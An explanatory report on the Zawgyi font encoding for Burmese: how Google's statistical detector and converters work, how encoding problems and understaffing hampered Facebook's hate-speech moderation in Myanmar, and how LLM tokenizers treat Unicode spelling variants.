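This makes the two encodings easy to confuse. U+103B is an ordinary sign in both, so its presence alone doesn't identify the encoding. If Zawgyi had used code points that never occur in standard Burmese, a single one would often have been enough to identify it.

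### One word in both encodings

Google's slides link to two searches for မြန်မာနိုင်ငံ, "the country Myanmar", one in each encoding. The word has four syllables and thirteen code points either way:

| Syllable | Standard Unicode | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| မြန် (*myan*) | U+1019 U+103C U+1014 U+103A | U+103B U+1019 U+1014 U+1039 |
| မာ (*ma*) | U+1019 U+102C | U+1019 U+102C |
| နိုင် (*naing*) | U+1014 U+102D U+102F U+1004 U+103A | U+108F U+102D U+102F U+1004 U+1039 |
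| ငံ (*ngan*) | U+1004 U+1036 | U+1004 U+1036 |

Nine of the thirteen letters and signs have the same code point in both versions, and two syllables are identical. In the first syllable, the medial r changes from U+103C to U+103B and moves in front of the m, because its line starts to the left of the consonant. The asat changes from U+103A to U+1039. In the third syllable, Zawgyi uses U+108F, an n without its tail, to make room for the vowel sign underneath.

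A program that reads the Zawgyi version as standard Unicode gets a very different text. It starts with a medial y that has no consonant. U+1039 puts the m of the second syllable below the n of the first. U+108F is a tone mark in Rumai Palaung, a minority language, so the two vowel signs after it have no consonant. At the end, one *ng* sits below another.

Normalization leaves both the Zawgyi and standard versions unchanged. It could not safely convert Zawgyi to standard Burmese, because U+103B is a medial y in standard Burmese, and a rule that always turned it into a medial r would damage correct text.

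### Why hand-written rules mistake Shan for Zawgyi

Programmers first tried to identify Zawgyi with hand-written rules. A natural rule would flag any text containing code points from U+1060 to U+1097, which standard Burmese rarely uses. The rule would also flag ordinary Shan, whose letter for k is U+1075, and a converter would then replace correct Shan letters with pieces of Burmese ones.

Google's search engine identified Zawgyi with regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, and Carr and colleagues describe the results as poor. The rules missed Zawgyi text and wrongly flagged other text as Zawgyi, so documents in Mon or Shan came out mangled, and Karen was at risk too. The Unicode Consortium now advises against detectors with hand-coded rules because of these errors, but programmers still use them. For example, *Knayi Myanmar Script*, a library for handling Burmese text, applies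 its own rules unless the programmer switches on Google's detector.

Rules also tend to label a text as either Zawgyi or Unicode, and neither label is right for a post that contains both. Facebook noted in 2019 that publishers in Myanmar often put the same message in both encodings in one post.

### How the statistical detector works

Google replaced its rules with a model that estimates the probability that a text is in Zawgyi. Carr and colleagues compared a Markov chain with a model based on pairs of code points and with an LSTM, a type of neural network. They chose the Markov chain and released it as an open-source library, myanmar-tools, which Facebook and others also adopted.

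A Markov chain describes a text as a series of steps from one character to the next, where the probability of each step depends only on the current character. The detector has two sets of these probabilities, one for standard Unicode and one for Zawgyi. For example, a vowel sign often follows U+1039 in Zawgyi, where U+1039 ends a consonant. This should almost never happen in standard Unicode, where a consonant has to follow U+1039.

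*detector demo*, a web page that shows the calculation for any text, gives the formula. For each step, the detector calculates log(Pu) − log(Pz), where Pu is the probability of the step in Unicode text and Pz its probability in Zawgyi. The result is positive if the step is more typical of Unicode and negative if it is more typical of Zawgyi. The detector adds up these numbers, including one for the step into the first character and one for the step out of the last. The total is the score, and the probability that the text is Zawgyi is

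1 / (1 + e^score)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so e^score is the whole text's probability under the Unicode model divided by its probability under the Zawgyi model. If the two encodings were equally common, a text with a score of 0 would be equally likely to be in either. One text in the slides scores −24.0087, so it is almost certainly Zawgyi. Another scores +10.6639, so the probability that it is Zawgyi is about 1 in 43,000.

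The detector can identify Zawgyi from a very short text. *Tools for processing font encodings used in Myanmar*, the Myanmar Tools guide for Python programmers, uses the string U+1019 U+1039 U+1038, which consists of an m, the sign that differs in meaning between the two encodings, and a tone mark. In Zawgyi this is a normal end to a syllable, as in the word for "road". In standard Unicode, U+1039 should be followed by a consonant, which is drawn underneath, but here a tone mark follows it. The detector returns a probability of 0.999772 that the string is Zawgyi, which corresponds to a score of about −8.4, or odds of roughly 4,400 to 1.

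That score is the sum of four steps: start to m, m to U+1039, U+1039 to the tone mark, and tone mark to end. The guide does not list the separate values, but made-up values of −0.2, −3.1, −5.0 and −0.1 would give the right total. A step worth −5.0 is about 150 times as likely in Zawgyi as in Unicode, so one pair of characters that looks impossible in Unicode can be enough to identify the text as Zawgyi.

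The detector avoids many of the old false alarms because of its training data. *myanmar-tools* (2020) explains that the model was trained on several megabytes of web pages. The retraining instructions call for Burmese in both encodings and for Shan, Mon, Karen and Pali, so the model can learn that steps between Shan letters are normal in Unicode text. It ignores Latin letters and Burmese digits, so adding "hello" to a Burmese message does not change the result.

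The formula assumes that the whole text is in one encoding. If someone adds a short threat in Zawgyi to the end of a long post in standard Unicode, the positive numbers from the post could outweigh the negative ones from the threat, and the threat would stay unconverted. Checking each sentence separately would help, but the detector would have less text to work with each time.

### Choosing a threshold

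Software needs a probability threshold above which it treats a text as Zawgyi. The library's documentation recommends 0.05 when missing Zawgyi would be the worse mistake, for instance if a person will look at the result. According to the documentation, fewer than 1% of Zawgyi texts go undetected at that threshold. For automatic conversion it recommends 0.95, which wrongly flags fewer than 1% of Unicode texts. *Knayi Myanmar Script* can use both thresholds, treating anything below 0.05 as Unicode and anything above 0.95 as Zawgyi.

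The share of flagged texts that are really Zawgyi depends on how common Zawgyi is, as well as on these error rates. In Google's search queries from mid-2017, strongly Zawgyi queries outnumbered strongly Unicode ones by about 87 to 1. The formula gives a query with a score of +3 a 5% chance of being Zawgyi, because it treats the two encodings as equally common. Adjusting for the 87 to 1 ratio raises that chance to about 81%.

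Where Zawgyi has become rare, many of the posts a detector flags can be false alarms. If one post in a hundred is Zawgyi and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the share is about half. The documentation therefore suggests a higher threshold when most of the text is Unicode, and says the best method is to test thresholds on labelled examples of the text in question. A service that has not changed its threshold since 2018 may now be damaging a fair amount of correct text.

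### Converting the text

Conversion is more mechanical than detection. The library uses rules from the Common Locale Data Repository, a collection of language data that the Unicode Consortium maintains. ICU, a widely used software library for Unicode text, includes the same rules, so programmers rarely need to write their own.

The first syllable of the word for Myanmar shows what the rules have to accomplish:

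| Stage | Code points |
|---|---|
| Zawgyi | U+103B U+1019 U+1014 U+1039 |
| after changing the numbers | U+103C U+1019 U+1014 U+103A |
| after moving the medial r behind the m | U+1019 U+103C U+1014 U+103A |

A converter also has to merge the different shapes of a letter, so that the shortened n, U+108F, becomes the ordinary U+1014. To convert in the other direction, it has to choose the right shape for each position.

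The five signs that differ by one place are easy to convert incorrectly. If a program changes every U+1039 to U+103A, and then every U+103A to U+103B, it turns each asat into a medial y. It has to make all the changes in one pass or start from the highest code point.

For the same reason, converting text that is already standard corrupts it. The name မြန်မာ turns into မွနျမာ, with a w in place of the r and a y in place of the asat. The result consists of valid Burmese code points, so software may not detect the error, and a keyword filter that would have matched the original will miss the converted text.

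### Why short texts are hard

Some short texts have the same code points in both encodings, so the detector cannot tell which encoding was used. Examples include the syllables မာ and ငံ and many strings that are mostly consonants. According to the documentation, the detector may return any value for these texts. This is harmless, because the converter leaves them unchanged. A programmer can identify such texts by checking whether the converter's output matches its input.

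The harder cases are texts that are well formed in both encodings but mean different things. U+1019 U+103D is မှ, a common word for "from", in Zawgyi, but မွ, an m with a medial w, in standard Unicode. In a longer sentence, software could usually identify the encoding from the neighbouring words, but a two-character comment may not have any.

Google had to deal with this because search queries are short. In mid-2017 its detector was uncertain about 20.5% of Burmese queries and classed only 0.9% as strongly Unicode. The share of people who typed in Unicode may have been higher, because an unknown share of the uncertain queries was also in standard Unicode.

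The converter left most of the uncertain queries unchanged, so their encoding made no difference. For the rest, which the slides put at 3%, Google could search for both the original query and the converted one. This takes some extra computation and may return a few irrelevant results, but it still finds the right pages whichever encoding the query used. A keyword filter could likewise check both versions of an uncertain message, though this would produce some false matches.

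### The switch of 2019 and what remains

Over 90% of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi in August 2018, according to Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (2018). The government had decided to switch the country to Unicode. The communications ministry announced that importers could bring in only phones with Unicode, according to Coconuts' *Move aside, Zawgyi, Unicode is in town*. The country set 1 October 2019 as the date for the general switch, and a vice president of the Myanmar Computer Federation, an industry body, said that all government departments had migrated by April 2019.

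The federation concentrated on telephone companies, publishers, device makers, programmers and repair shops because it believed users would follow. Three telephone companies, Ooredoo, MPT and Telenor, promised to use only Unicode from October. In September the information ministry sent media companies an email, which Frontier Myanmar noticed was written in Zawgyi, telling them that their websites and social media posts had to use Unicode too.

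One specialist at a technology centre in Yangon thought that many people would switch to Unicode within three months and that some would not. Ye Myat Thu doubted that most Zawgyi users could manage the switch. Old posts and messages also stay in Zawgyi when their authors buy new phones, and Ye Myat Thu asked what companies such as Facebook and Google would do with that data.

Measurements of how widely Zawgyi has been used since 2019 are hard to find. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) still calls Zawgyi the most widely used Burmese font, but it gives no count and may be repeating older descriptions. *Myanmar XNLI* (Htet and Dras, 2025), a test of how well language models reason in Burmese, lists non-standard encodings among the reasons language technology for Burmese lags behind, but doesn't estimate how much text they affect.

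Facebook's behaviour is better evidence. In 2019 the company said it would keep converting text for readers until most people in Myanmar were using Unicode. In February 2025 a Karen group began a month-long campaign to have Facebook switch conversion off so that people could write and read Karen correctly, according to KIC News (2025), a Karen news service. That July, Saw Aung Myin (2025) announced in an update to an online petition that Facebook had disabled automatic conversion on its main service and on Messenger.

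Zawgyi is probably now a minority encoding for new posts, since removing the converter while most readers still needed it would have made Facebook unreadable for them. The removal doesn't show that Zawgyi has disappeared, because Facebook may also have acted in response to the complaints, and its users are not the only people who write Burmese. A safety system for Burmese still needs to handle Zawgyi, particularly in old text, but it should no longer assume that a message whose encoding is uncertain is probably Zawgyi.

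### Font encodings on Latin code points

Other Asian languages have had font encodings too, but many of these reuse the numbers of Latin letters and punctuation. The text makes sense only in the right font, and in any other it looks like random typing:

| Encoding | Intended word | What an ordinary font shows |
|---|---|---|
| Kruti Dev (Hindi) | भारत, "India" | Hkkjr |
| Bijoy (Bengali) | বাংলা, "Bengali" | evsjv |
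| Preeti (Nepali) | नेपाल, "Nepal" | g]kfn |
| VNI (Vietnamese) | Việt | Vieät |
| TCVN3 (Vietnamese) | Việt | ViÖt |

Kruti Dev, like Zawgyi, stores pieces of letters. In *Hkkjr*, the first k is the vertical stroke that completes the consonant *bh*, and the second is the vowel *a*. Unlike the others, TCVN3 comes from a Vietnamese national standard. Normalization doesn't repair text in any of these encodings, because Unicode defines H only as the Latin letter.

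These encodings probably matter less than Zawgyi for social media posts. A writer usually can't choose a post's font, so readers would also see *Hkkjr*, and few would understand it. The encodings matter more in documents, which can specify a font. A program that extracts only the text from a Hindi document may pass a string of Latin letters to a filter, which may not even recognise the language as Hindi.

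A font's name can make the encoding easier to identify if the software keeps it. *ChakmaNMT* (2024), a translation project for Chakma, an endangered language of Bangladesh and India, started from documents in various fonts, each with its own mapping to Latin code points. The team copied the text into files that preserved the fonts and wrote a program that converted seven of the fonts to a single Unicode font. A chat message in Zawgyi doesn't include a font name.

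Old encodings can also distort measurements. *Tone Generation in an Unsupported Language* (2026) studied machine translation into Limbum, a language of Cameroon whose older texts use an accent to identify certain vowels. In ordinary Unicode the accent looks like a tone mark, so 48% of the words in the unconverted New Testament appear to carry one. Training on Unicode text improved translation by only 0.7 points on a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation. But the same translations from a model trained on the old encoding scored 2.2 points higher before conversion to Unicode than after it, because each tone sign counted as an extra matching letter.

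## What happened to content moderation in Myanmar

Facebook's record in Myanmar is the best-documented case of a company trying to moderate text in Zawgyi. It did this badly for years, partly because encoding problems made hate speech harder for software to recognise and for users to report. Facebook also had almost nobody who could read Burmese in either encoding, while organised groups were using the site to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority.

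### Four reviewers for 7.3 million users

In 2014 Facebook had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin, according to Steve Stecklow's August 2018 Reuters investigation, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*. By 2015 Facebook had about four, in Dublin and Manila, for 7.3 million active users in Myanmar.

At first, the people in Manila who handled posts from Myanmar spoke English but not Burmese. One worker told Reuters that when the staff couldn't understand suspected hate speech, they said so and left Facebook to deal with it. Converting the posts to standard Unicode would not have helped the staff understand them.

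Former reviewers who read Burmese said they sometimes had only a few seconds to judge a post, and that their training encouraged them to leave doubtful ones up. They worked through a long queue of posts, most of which users had reported, and didn't look for hate speech themselves. Facebook replied that it sets no quota for reviewers and encourages them to take the time they need.

Sometimes the obstacle was Facebook's rules. Htaike Htaike Aung, an internet policy advocate from Myanmar, met with the company in 2013 and described a photograph of a pile of bamboo sticks, with a caption telling people to prepare for a riot. Someone had reported it, but Facebook left it up because it didn't break the company's rules. She told this story to the Associated Press, whose 2021 report CBS News carried as *Violent hate speech continues to thrive on Facebook in Myanmar*.

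### An organised campaign

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of violence against the Rohingya, and about 700,000 people fled. Stecklow reports that a United Nations investigator said the following March that Facebook had "turned into a beast". Another UN body later reviewed 43 Facebook pages and 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017. According to Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), it concluded that coordinated campaigns had dehumanised the Rohingya and spread false stories about them before and during the violence.

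Victoire Rio, who led the Myanmar Tech Accountability Network, describes the methods in a 2020 policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute. The main groups using them were the military and Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement. Their supporters coordinated through Messenger and, it seems, secret groups, and trolls took over the comments under critics' posts. Many people also believe that they reported critics en masse to get their accounts banned. Since Facebook's reviewers worked mostly from user reports, false reports would have taken up some of the reviewers' time.

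Facebook usually responded by removing individual posts, often more than 48 hours after they appeared. People it banned could return with new profiles. The monk Wirathu, one of the best-known anti-Muslim preachers, created at least three in succession, often reusing the same name and photograph. Facebook banned the last known one in January 2018. A better text filter would have caught more of the posts, but it would have done little about the networks of accounts behind them.

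Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity*, a report on Facebook's role in the violence, calls inadequate staffing before 2017 a significant factor in the failure to remove anti-Rohingya posts. It also blames Facebook's algorithms for promoting posts that incited hatred. A ranking system that favours posts with many reactions can do this without interpreting the text, so the encoding hardly affects it.

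### What Zawgyi made harder

A Facebook official told Reuters in 2018 that the company's systems had trouble identifying slurs and other hate speech in Burmese because of the way fonts often appear on screen. More precisely, the problem was the conflict between Zawgyi and standard Unicode, since a text classifier processes code points rather than the text displayed on screen.

Not every word has this problem. The slur that appears most often in accounts of the crisis is *kalar*, a term for Muslims of South Asian descent. Its usual spelling has the same code points in both encodings, while the word for "kill" does not:

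| Word | Standard Unicode | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| ကုလား (*kalar*) | U+1000 U+102F U+101C U+102C U+1038 | the same |
| သတ် ("kill") | U+101E U+1010 U+103A | U+101E U+1010 U+1039 |

A banned-word list could therefore have caught the slur on nearly any phone in Myanmar. In May 2017 Facebook removed many posts containing it, with poor results. Rio points out that *kalar* is also part of the ordinary words for "chickpea" and "chair", and Burmese doesn't normally put spaces between words, so a program can't simply search for the slur as a separate word. The word was also once a neutral term for foreigners, and people need to use it to discuss racism.

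Software has to use the surrounding words to tell a threat from a recipe, and Zawgyi makes those words harder to recognise. A classifier that has learned the standard spelling of "kill" won't recognise the Zawgyi spelling unless its training examples included both. If there are few examples to begin with, splitting them between two encodings leaves the classifier even fewer to learn from in each.

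Encoding is a weaker excuse for leaving up posts that a simple search could have found. In August 2018 Stecklow found a post from December 2013, still online, that used the same slur and called for treating the Rohingya as Hitler had treated the Jews. Reuters found over 1,000 posts, comments and pornographic images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims.

In the most famous example of Facebook's trouble with Burmese, its translation feature turned an August 2017 post that called for killing every *kalar* in Myanmar into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Encoding may have contributed to the error, but Reuters doesn't give the post's encoding, and a shortage of Burmese text with English translations could also explain it. Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistake is only indirect evidence about moderation.

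Zawgyi also made it harder for people to report posts. In August 2018, when over 90% of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, Facebook acknowledged in a statement that users reported little harmful content in Burmese. It attributed this to problems with its reporting tools and font display, and to users' unfamiliarity with its rules. Zawgyi phones couldn't properly display Facebook's help pages if those pages were in standard Unicode. The difficulty of reporting probably mattered a lot, because most of the reviewers' work came from user reports.

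In response, Facebook stopped offering Zawgyi as an interface language to new users and improved the converters for existing users. The interface change affected how people saw buttons, help pages and reporting tools, but it left their posts as typed, so those needed a separate converter.

### How Facebook converted the text

Facebook's engineers first converted the classifiers' input text to standard Unicode. The company had been using a library of hand-written patterns to detect Zawgyi. It replaced the library with Google's statistical detector, which it describes as a major improvement in accuracy.

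The engineers adopted Google's method but trained the model on public Facebook posts whose encoding they already knew. A detector trained on web pages such as news articles may do badly on Facebook posts, which are shorter and less formal, with slang, abbreviations and typing errors.

Converting posts for human readers was harder because Facebook also had to know which encoding each reader's phone used. Phones don't report this, so the app infers it from how wide the phone draws a short string of Burmese code points. Facebook doesn't name its test string, but U+1000 U+1039 U+1000 would work. A phone with a standard Unicode font puts the second k (U+1000) below the first, so the string is one letter wide. A Zawgyi phone draws the two side by side, with a small sign above, so the string is about twice as wide.

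The app includes the result in its later requests to Facebook's servers, in the field that gives the user's language and country. The server can then convert any post whose encoding doesn't match the phone's. By 2019 this worked on both Facebook and Messenger.

Facebook was fairly open about the limits of this system. People had typed Zawgyi into user names, comments, video subtitles and private messages as well as posts, and no single pipeline handled them all, so the engineers had to add conversion in many places and could easily miss one. This casts some doubt on the company's statement that it converted "all content" before classification. It may have meant only the content that went to those classifiers.

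Running the detector every time someone loaded a page would have taken too much computing power. The server also couldn't run the width test when it sent a notification, because it sends notifications without a request from the phone. Many messages and comments were too short for reliable detection, which is a weakness in a moderation system because a comment of two or three words can be an insult or a threat.

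### Whether conversion explains the improvement

Facebook's main evidence of progress is the share of removed hate speech that it had found before anyone reported it. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, gives the figures for three quarters. Facebook was also hiring reviewers during this time:

| Period | Share found by Facebook itself | Reviewers who knew Burmese |
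|---|---|---|
| last quarter of 2017 | 13% | no figure published |
| second quarter of 2018 | 52% | over 60 by June |
| third quarter of 2018 | 63% | 99 by early November |

Conversion probably did not cause most of this rise. Facebook's engineers write that they worked on the classifiers after removing Zawgyi as an option for new users, and the August 2018 statement describes that removal as still under way. If they have the order right, the share had already risen by 39 of the eventual 50 percentage points by the end of the second quarter, before the new converter was introduced. The older pattern-based converter may have helped before then, but Facebook doesn't explain where it was using that converter.

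Conversion could have contributed to the later rise from 52% to 63%, but so could the reviewers Facebook was adding throughout 2018. The company credited the increase up to June to its spending on detection technology and people, and didn't mention conversion as a cause.

Hiring more reviewers can raise this share even if the software stays the same. In 2018 Facebook's software mostly flagged posts for a person to check, and Guy Rosen, a vice president there, wrote that May that the technology still didn't work very well without review. A flagged post doesn't count as a removal while it waits in a queue, so with more reviewers, more of the posts the software correctly flagged are removed and counted.

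The figure also depends on how much users report. In the third quarter of 2018 Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of content, so it had found roughly 40,000 itself and presumably learned of the other 24,000 from user reports. If users had reported half as much, the figure would have been about 77%, even though the software would have found the same posts. Fixing the reporting tools for Zawgyi users might well have lowered the figure while improving moderation.

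The calculation leaves out posts that nobody found. A company that removes 100 hateful posts, 63 of them on its own initiative, gets the same 63% whether it has missed 50 others or 50,000. Assuming that removals in late 2017 were no higher than a year later, Rio estimated from the percentages that Facebook's systems found at most 2,000 to 3,000 violations a month, in a country with nearly 20 million users.

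Mistaken removals count as successes too. Rio told Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon (*On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*) that moderation errors had visibly increased in the third quarter of 2018, the period the 63% figure covers. In October, Facebook blocked the Myanmar Pressphoto Agency's page for nearly 10 hours after the agency posted news photographs of a rally where Wirathu spoke. The agency's founder thought that software had recognised the monk's face and some banners in the photographs. If so, better text conversion wouldn't have prevented the block.

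Conversion probably did help, since so much of the country's text was in Zawgyi. Facebook could have measured the benefit by running one classifier on the same labelled posts with and without conversion and comparing how many hateful posts it found. Its public statements on Myanmar include no such comparison, and the quarterly percentages are a poor substitute.

### Facebook's account and its critics'

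Facebook and its critics agree that Zawgyi was a problem but disagree about how large it was. In August 2018, Facebook called the display of text one of the biggest problems it faced in Myanmar. Warofka added in November that the lack of a single standard made automatic detection harder, weakened account security and reduced support for the country's other languages.

Rio supported the move to Unicode and called it "incredibly important to the future of Myanmar's digitalisation". But she thought Facebook still had too few reviewers. The 99 it had in November 2018 amounted to one for every 202,000 users in Myanmar, compared with one for every 115,000 worldwide, even though Myanmar was a higher-risk country than average. Many of those jobs were in Ireland and required permission to work there, so they tended to go to people who had left Myanmar before most of the country was online. They could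 read the posts but might not know the latest slang or political references.

Her 2020 brief also describes how slowly Facebook handled warnings. Groups from Myanmar briefed the company at its California headquarters at least five times from 2014 onwards and urged it to hire local experts. In an emergency they had to email or message policy staff, who lacked the language skills and authority to act and worked outside Myanmar's office hours. Encoding did not cause this delay, because by then someone had already read the dangerous post, understood it and reported it.

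Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, which interviewed around 60 people and organisations as well as Facebook staff. One of the 29 main recommendations in BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) is that Facebook take part in the Unicode campaign. BSR expected the switch to Unicode to make reporting easier and to help against hate speech, though it mistakenly wrote that Facebook had disabled Unicode, rather than Zawgyi, for new users. Almost everyone BSR consulted agreed on another recommendation, that Facebook have a dedicated team inside the country.

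Some of the people BSR interviewed doubted that software could handle Burmese at all, citing both the script and the shortage of Burmese text for training. Conversion lets developers combine Zawgyi and Unicode examples into one collection, but it can't supply examples that nobody has gathered or labelled.

Facebook paid for BSR's work, which created a possible conflict of interest, although BSR kept editorial control. Michael Lwin, who ran a social enterprise in Yangon that BSR had consulted, was blunter than BSR. He told Cheney (2018), in *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond*, that Facebook responded to trouble with "damage control". He wanted it to hire anthropologists, specialists in online speech, and a senior executive who could overrule Mark Zuckerberg on hate speech.

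The most damaging evidence came from a large set of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reports that the documents show the company had known for years that it lacked moderators who understood local languages and cultures. According to CBS News, an employee wrote in a May 2020 document that a hate speech text classifier was available for Myanmar but that nobody was using or maintaining it.

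Converting text before it reaches a classifier helps only if the classifier is running. The employee may have meant one classifier among several, so the document doesn't prove that Facebook had no automatic detection in Burmese. But if the company had already built the converter and was neglecting a classifier that depended on it, Zawgyi probably wasn't the main obstacle in 2020.

The documents also describe a measure that didn't depend on reading text. Facebook tried showing fewer people the posts of users who repeatedly broke its rules. This worked well in Ethiopia and poorly in Myanmar, and the engineers didn't know why.

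Rio's 2020 assessment supports the same conclusion. She credits the new reviewers and classifiers with making Facebook more proactive, but found that the classifiers' accuracy was "widely inadequate" and that people who had done nothing wrong were often penalized. Myanmar's minority languages had no classifiers, so moderation in those languages depended entirely on user reports, which Facebook's sorting system often mishandled. Text conversion had been in place for more than a year by then. Zawgyi had made moderation worse, but converting the text did not address most of the other causes of its failures.

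### An error of meaning

A case from 2021 shows how moderation can fail even when everyone can read the text. That April, two months after a military coup, a user in Myanmar posted ideas in Burmese for cutting off the new regime's funding. The post included an insult using the word တရုတ် (*ta-yote*), which can mean either China or Chinese people. Facebook's rules banned profanity aimed at people for their nationality, but allowed it against countries and governments.

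Facebook removed the post as an attack on Chinese people. The user appealed and asked for a reviewer who understood the language of Myanmar. But all four reviewers who examined the post or a shared copy of it were on Facebook's Burmese team, and all judged that it broke the rules. The Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, reversed their decision in its *Myanmar bot* ruling.

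The Board consulted two translators, one inside Myanmar and one outside, and both were sure that the word referred to the Chinese state. The sentence was about China's financial policies in Hong Kong, and the rest of the post was about politics. About half a million people had seen it and none had reported it. Facebook explained that it treated the phrase as an insult to both the people and the country unless the writer made clear that they meant only the country. It had not published this policy.

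Conversion could not have helped here, because the word has the same two meanings in either encoding. The writer of the post had also replaced the swear word စောက် (*sout*) with a dollar sign, which Burmese readers understand as an abbreviation. Conversion doesn't change the dollar sign, so software has to learn it separately as slang.

The error could also have spread to Facebook's classifiers. Facebook found the post because it had picked a shared copy at random for a reviewer to label as training data. The reviewer marked it as hate speech, and an automated account then located the original and sent it for review. If enough reviewers make the same mistake, a classifier will learn to repeat it, even if its input text is clean.

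### The audit of 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence comes from Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group that tested Facebook's moderation between August 2025 and July 2026. Its researchers collected 232 public posts that they judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. They watched each post for a month without interfering, reported any that were still up, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

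| Stage | Gone | Still online |
|---|---|---|
| after one month | 57% | 43% |
| after the group's reports | 58% | 42% |
| after its appeals | 64% | 36% |

The 57% is not comparable to the 63% that Facebook published in 2018. The 63% is a share of removals, while the 57% is a share of hateful posts that outsiders had found, which is closer to what the public wants to know. The 57% may still overstate how much Facebook removed, because a deleted post leaves the same notice whoever deleted it, and some users may have deleted their own posts.

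When the group reported posts, Facebook accepted only 3% of the reports, rejected 89% and never answered the other 8%. It accepted 15% of appeals. The group used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar, so other users would probably have had a similar experience.

Most rejections of reports came after exactly 96 or 120 hours, and most rejections of appeals after exactly 156 hours, while acceptances came at irregular times. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook may close cases automatically at a deadline, but can't rule out another routine, such as batch processing. If Facebook does close cases automatically at a deadline, neither the wording nor the encoding of those posts affected the outcome.

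The posts would be difficult for software to judge in any case. Three quarters contained slurs or mockery of a group's identity, and 61% accused a whole group of being criminals or a threat. Only 1% called for immediate violence, but that count excludes the most dangerous posts, which the researchers had reported at once. More than half of the posts were about the Rohingya.

The group found posts through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and tips from other organisations, so the percentages don't describe all hate speech in Myanmar. Facebook might also disagree that every post broke its rules, especially since it loosened its approach in January 2025, when Zuckerberg promised "more speech and fewer mistakes". Worldwide, its removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. The audit can't show how much this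 affected Myanmar, but a policy change on that scale could easily outweigh any gain from better text processing.

Human Rights Myanmar's report doesn't mention Zawgyi, Unicode or fonts. Encoding may no longer trouble people who monitor hate speech, which would fit the decline of Zawgyi since the national switch in 2019. But the researchers could also have missed the problem because of how they searched. If they typed their keywords in standard Unicode and Facebook's search didn't convert them, they would have missed many Zawgyi posts, which are also the most likely to slip past a filter. The group could check part of this by running Google's detector on the posts it saved and comparing the encodings of those that disappeared with those that stayed up. To find any Zawgyi posts it missed, it would have to repeat the searches with each keyword in both encodings.

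## What tokenizers do with the variants

The tokenizer of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, normalizes text first, so every canonically equivalent spelling of *Việt* gets the same tokens. The tokenizers of Meta's Llama 3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o have no normalizer, so the word's tokens depend on the keyboard used to type it. None of the three merges Zawgyi with standard Burmese.

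### From text to token numbers

*Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, describes the stages in order. The normalizer standardizes the text, for example by applying NFC or changing capitals to lower case. The pre-tokenizer then splits the text into pieces, which in English are mostly words. A tokenization algorithm turns each piece into one or more tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a later stage adds special tokens, such as one that marks the beginning of the text.

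Some tokenizers leave variants unchanged. The normalizer in Google's Gemma 3 has a single replacement rule, and the Llama tokenizer in Hugging Face's library doesn't normalize text at all.

Recent models mostly tokenize text with byte-pair encoding, which merges short tokens into longer ones. *From Bytes to Subwords* (van der Goot, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that every one with a size such as "7B" in its name used this method.

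Developers train the tokenizer before they train the model. In the common byte-level version, the training program starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary and counts again, until the vocabulary is full. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the size as 128,256 tokens for Llama 3.2 and 151,646 for Qwen3. When a user sends a message, the tokenizer applies the same merges to it, earliest-learned first.

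### Why the rarer spelling breaks into short pieces

Suppose the training text contains the letter ệ 1,000 times, 990 times as a single code point and 10 times fully decomposed. The single code point has the bytes E1 BB 87. The pair E1 BB also begins many other Vietnamese letters, so it is frequent and the program merges it early. The program may then merge that pair with 87, and later build a token for the whole word *Việt*.

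The decomposed form has the bytes 65 CC A3 CC 82, where 65 is the e, CC A3 the dot below and CC 82 the circumflex. With only ten examples, the pairs in this sequence may never be frequent enough to enter the vocabulary. In the worst case, the letter would then take five tokens instead of one. A large vocabulary probably has tokens for common accents, which would reduce the count.

Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer trained on web pages is more likely to have a single token for the misspelling "teh" than one trained on carefully edited text. They also point out that a tokenizer without normalization can have two tokens that both look like é. The model then has to learn from its training text that the two mean the same thing.

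Gorman and Pinter counted how many tokens accents and vowel signs add. An older LLaMA tokenizer used 63 tokens for a Spanish sentence with accents and 62 without. A Hebrew passage took 98 tokens with vowel signs and 42 without. Spanish accents are common and usually part of a composed letter, while Hebrew vowel signs are separate code points that most writers omit. These counts compare marked text with unmarked text, not two variants of one text, but they show that rare, separate marks can add many tokens.

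### Patterns that cut a letter from its mark

The pre-tokenizer can also break up a decomposed letter. It usually splits text with a regular expression, and many of these patterns treat letters and combining marks differently. Unicode classifies ệ as a letter but the separate dot below as a mark. The pattern from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, takes each unbroken run of letters as a piece, so it splits the fully decomposed *Việt* into *Vie*, the two marks, and *t*.

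The merging algorithm never joins tokens across these cuts, in training or in use. Even if half of all Vietnamese text were decomposed, a tokenizer with this pattern could not learn a single token for e and its dot.

Llama 3 and Qwen3 use a slightly different pattern, which lets a piece begin with one character that is neither a letter nor a digit. This keeps the space before an English word attached to the word, but it also separates the dot from its vowel in text typed on Microsoft's Vietnamese keyboard, which stores ệ as ê and a separate dot. The pattern splits that spelling of *Việt* into *Viê* and a piece made of the dot and the *t*.

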